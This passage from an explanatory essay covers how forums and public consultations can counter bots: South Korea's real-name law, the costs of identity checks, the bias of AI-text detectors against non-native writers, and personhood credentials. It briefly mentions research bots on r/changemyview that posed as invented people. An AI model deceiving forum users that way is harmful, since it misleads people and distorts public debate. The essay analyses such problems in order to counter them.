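Stanford's video platform uses timed turns in real deliberations, but nobody has isolated their effect. Researchers could easily test it on the same software by switching the timer off for a random half of the groups. So far, the best evidence that a measure can spread participation more evenly comes from paying people for their first comment of the day, which is expensive.

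### Real names in South Korea

Forums already screen out suspicious accounts, which stops many spammers but also blocks first comments from genuine newcomers. In the Reddit data that Zhou and colleagues collected, bots posted about 10.2 million removal explanations, and more than half concerned the account rather than what the person had written. Common reasons for removal included a new account, a lack of verification and too little "karma", a score users earn from other people's upvotes.

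From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post, usually with the national registration number. Users could still post under a pseudonym, but the site's operator knew who they were. The government hoped this would reduce abuse.

Malicious comments fell only slightly, from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to about 13% a year later, according to the country's communications regulator. Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti found a larger drop in swearing on the forum they studied. The rule mainly affected people who posted once or twice, while heavy users largely carried on as before. In related work, Cho found that overall participation fell at first but later recovered.

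A study by Jisuk Woo and colleagues of the forum DC Inside found a sharper decline. The number of participants, counted by internet address, fell by more than two thirds. Internet addresses don't correspond exactly to people, though, and some users may have moved to another site. Together, the studies suggest that the rule put off occasional commenters more than the regulars who already wrote most of the comments. That would widen the participation gap even if the total number of comments recovered. The studies reveal much less about which social groups or political camps stopped commenting.

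South Koreans had reasons to be cautious about identifying themselves online. In January 2009, prosecutors arrested a blogger known as Minerva over his posts about the economy, though a court later acquitted him. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule in August 2012. It found no clear reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule had also made it hard for foreigners and others without a registration number to take part.

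Showing people's names doesn't guarantee civility. Yadin and colleagues cite a study by Rossini in which Facebook users, whose names were visible, were more uncivil than anonymous commenters on news sites. They also cite research in which making people identifiable reduced incivility, so the effect probably depends on the setting and on how others there behave.

### When an identity check does more harm than the bots

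Measures that keep out bots can also drive away cautious people, and whether they help on balance depends on how many there are of each. In the toy model, view A had 20 more supporters than view B, so 20 bots were enough to silence view A. An identity check that blocked every bot but scared off 20 of A's 60 supporters would erase the same lead.

An identity check would almost certainly have been worthwhile in the UK vaping consultation, at least for the accuracy of the count. The fake responses would have reversed the result had they been counted. The real responses favored the restrictions by about 22,200 to 5,700, so a check would have had to deter three quarters of the supporters and none of the opponents to produce a tie. Even the Korean rule probably didn't have such a one-sided effect. A check could still have made a poor sample worse, since teenagers were already nearly absent and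 some of them vape without their parents' knowledge.

Requiring every member of r/changemyview to show a passport would have blocked most of the identities the Zurich bots invented, but it could also have driven away people who wanted to discuss their sexuality, their employer or their religious doubts. In a debate forum, arguments and personal experience matter more than the number of responses, and many people share them only because they can stay anonymous. The case for verification is therefore stronger where officials count responses than in a debate forum.

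### Detecting AI text

Forums that don't want to ask who someone is could instead check whether their text was written by AI, but this can make people who write in a second language more likely to be wrongly flagged. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 essays from a test of English as a foreign language through seven AI-text detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of them as AI-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders.

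The detectors relied heavily on how predictable each word was. Language models tend to choose predictable words, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays sound more native, most of the false accusations disappeared and the error rate fell to about 12%.

Newer detectors are much better. A 2024 study by researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE exam for postgraduate applicants, found that detectors trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on were very accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared commercial products and found that Pangram flagged almost no medium-length or long human-written passages. The 61% figure should therefore not be used as an estimate for current detectors. But a political comment may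 be only two sentences with a spelling mistake, which gives a detector much less text to analyze than a long exam essay in a set format. A detector with an average error rate close to zero could also make more errors on a particular dialect or language.

A consultation that discards AI-written responses could exclude real people even if its detector were perfect. In the European tobacco consultation, Pangram classified roughly 22,750 of 65,000 responses as almost certainly written entirely by AI. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written responses, at most 650 of those flags would be mistakes. The other 22,100 or so would be correct, but many of those responses could have come from real people who agreed with what they sent. Discarding every flagged response could therefore exclude far more genuine participants through correct detections than through errors.

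### Proving that someone is human without learning who they are

The strongest reply to the conflict over identity checks is that a forum needs to know only that each account belongs to a different person, not anyone's name. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes how this could work. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then gives them a digital one. When the person joins a forum, their phone uses the credential to create a pseudonym that works only there. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing anything else, including whose credential it is.

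The same person would get the same pseudonym every time they joined a given forum, so they couldn't open 50 accounts or return under a new name after a ban. They would have a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites couldn't link the pseudonyms even if they compared records. A design like this would have limited each Zurich researcher to one account instead of several with invented identities. It would also make a cap of three comments apply to each person rather than to each account.

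An anonymous credential system has to persuade people who don't understand the mathematics. Someone who fears the government may not believe that a government credential is anonymous, and that doubt is reasonable in a country that has arrested bloggers. The issuer also needs a way to recognise people. Relying on official documents excludes people who don't have them, while relying on biometrics requires everyone to trust the issuer with data about their bodies. People can also sell or lend their credentials, although renting 90,000 of them to fake a majority would cost a campaign far more than using a script.

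Parts of this have been tried on a large scale. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, had scanned the irises of more than ten million people by 2025 to give them a credential proving they are human. Authorities in Spain, Kenya and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting the data, largely over privacy. European Union law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 and allows people to use pseudonyms where the law doesn't require them to identify themselves. These programs don't show how political discussion changes when a forum requires a credential, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of who comments with and without such a requirement.

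If it works as intended, the approach would suit people who need AI to write, because it checks the person rather than the text. A shopkeeper could ask a chatbot to tidy up her objection and submit it like anyone else. Every customer who scanned the Philip Morris poster could also submit a response. A credential would confirm that each was a real person responding once, but it would not show whose arguments they had sent.
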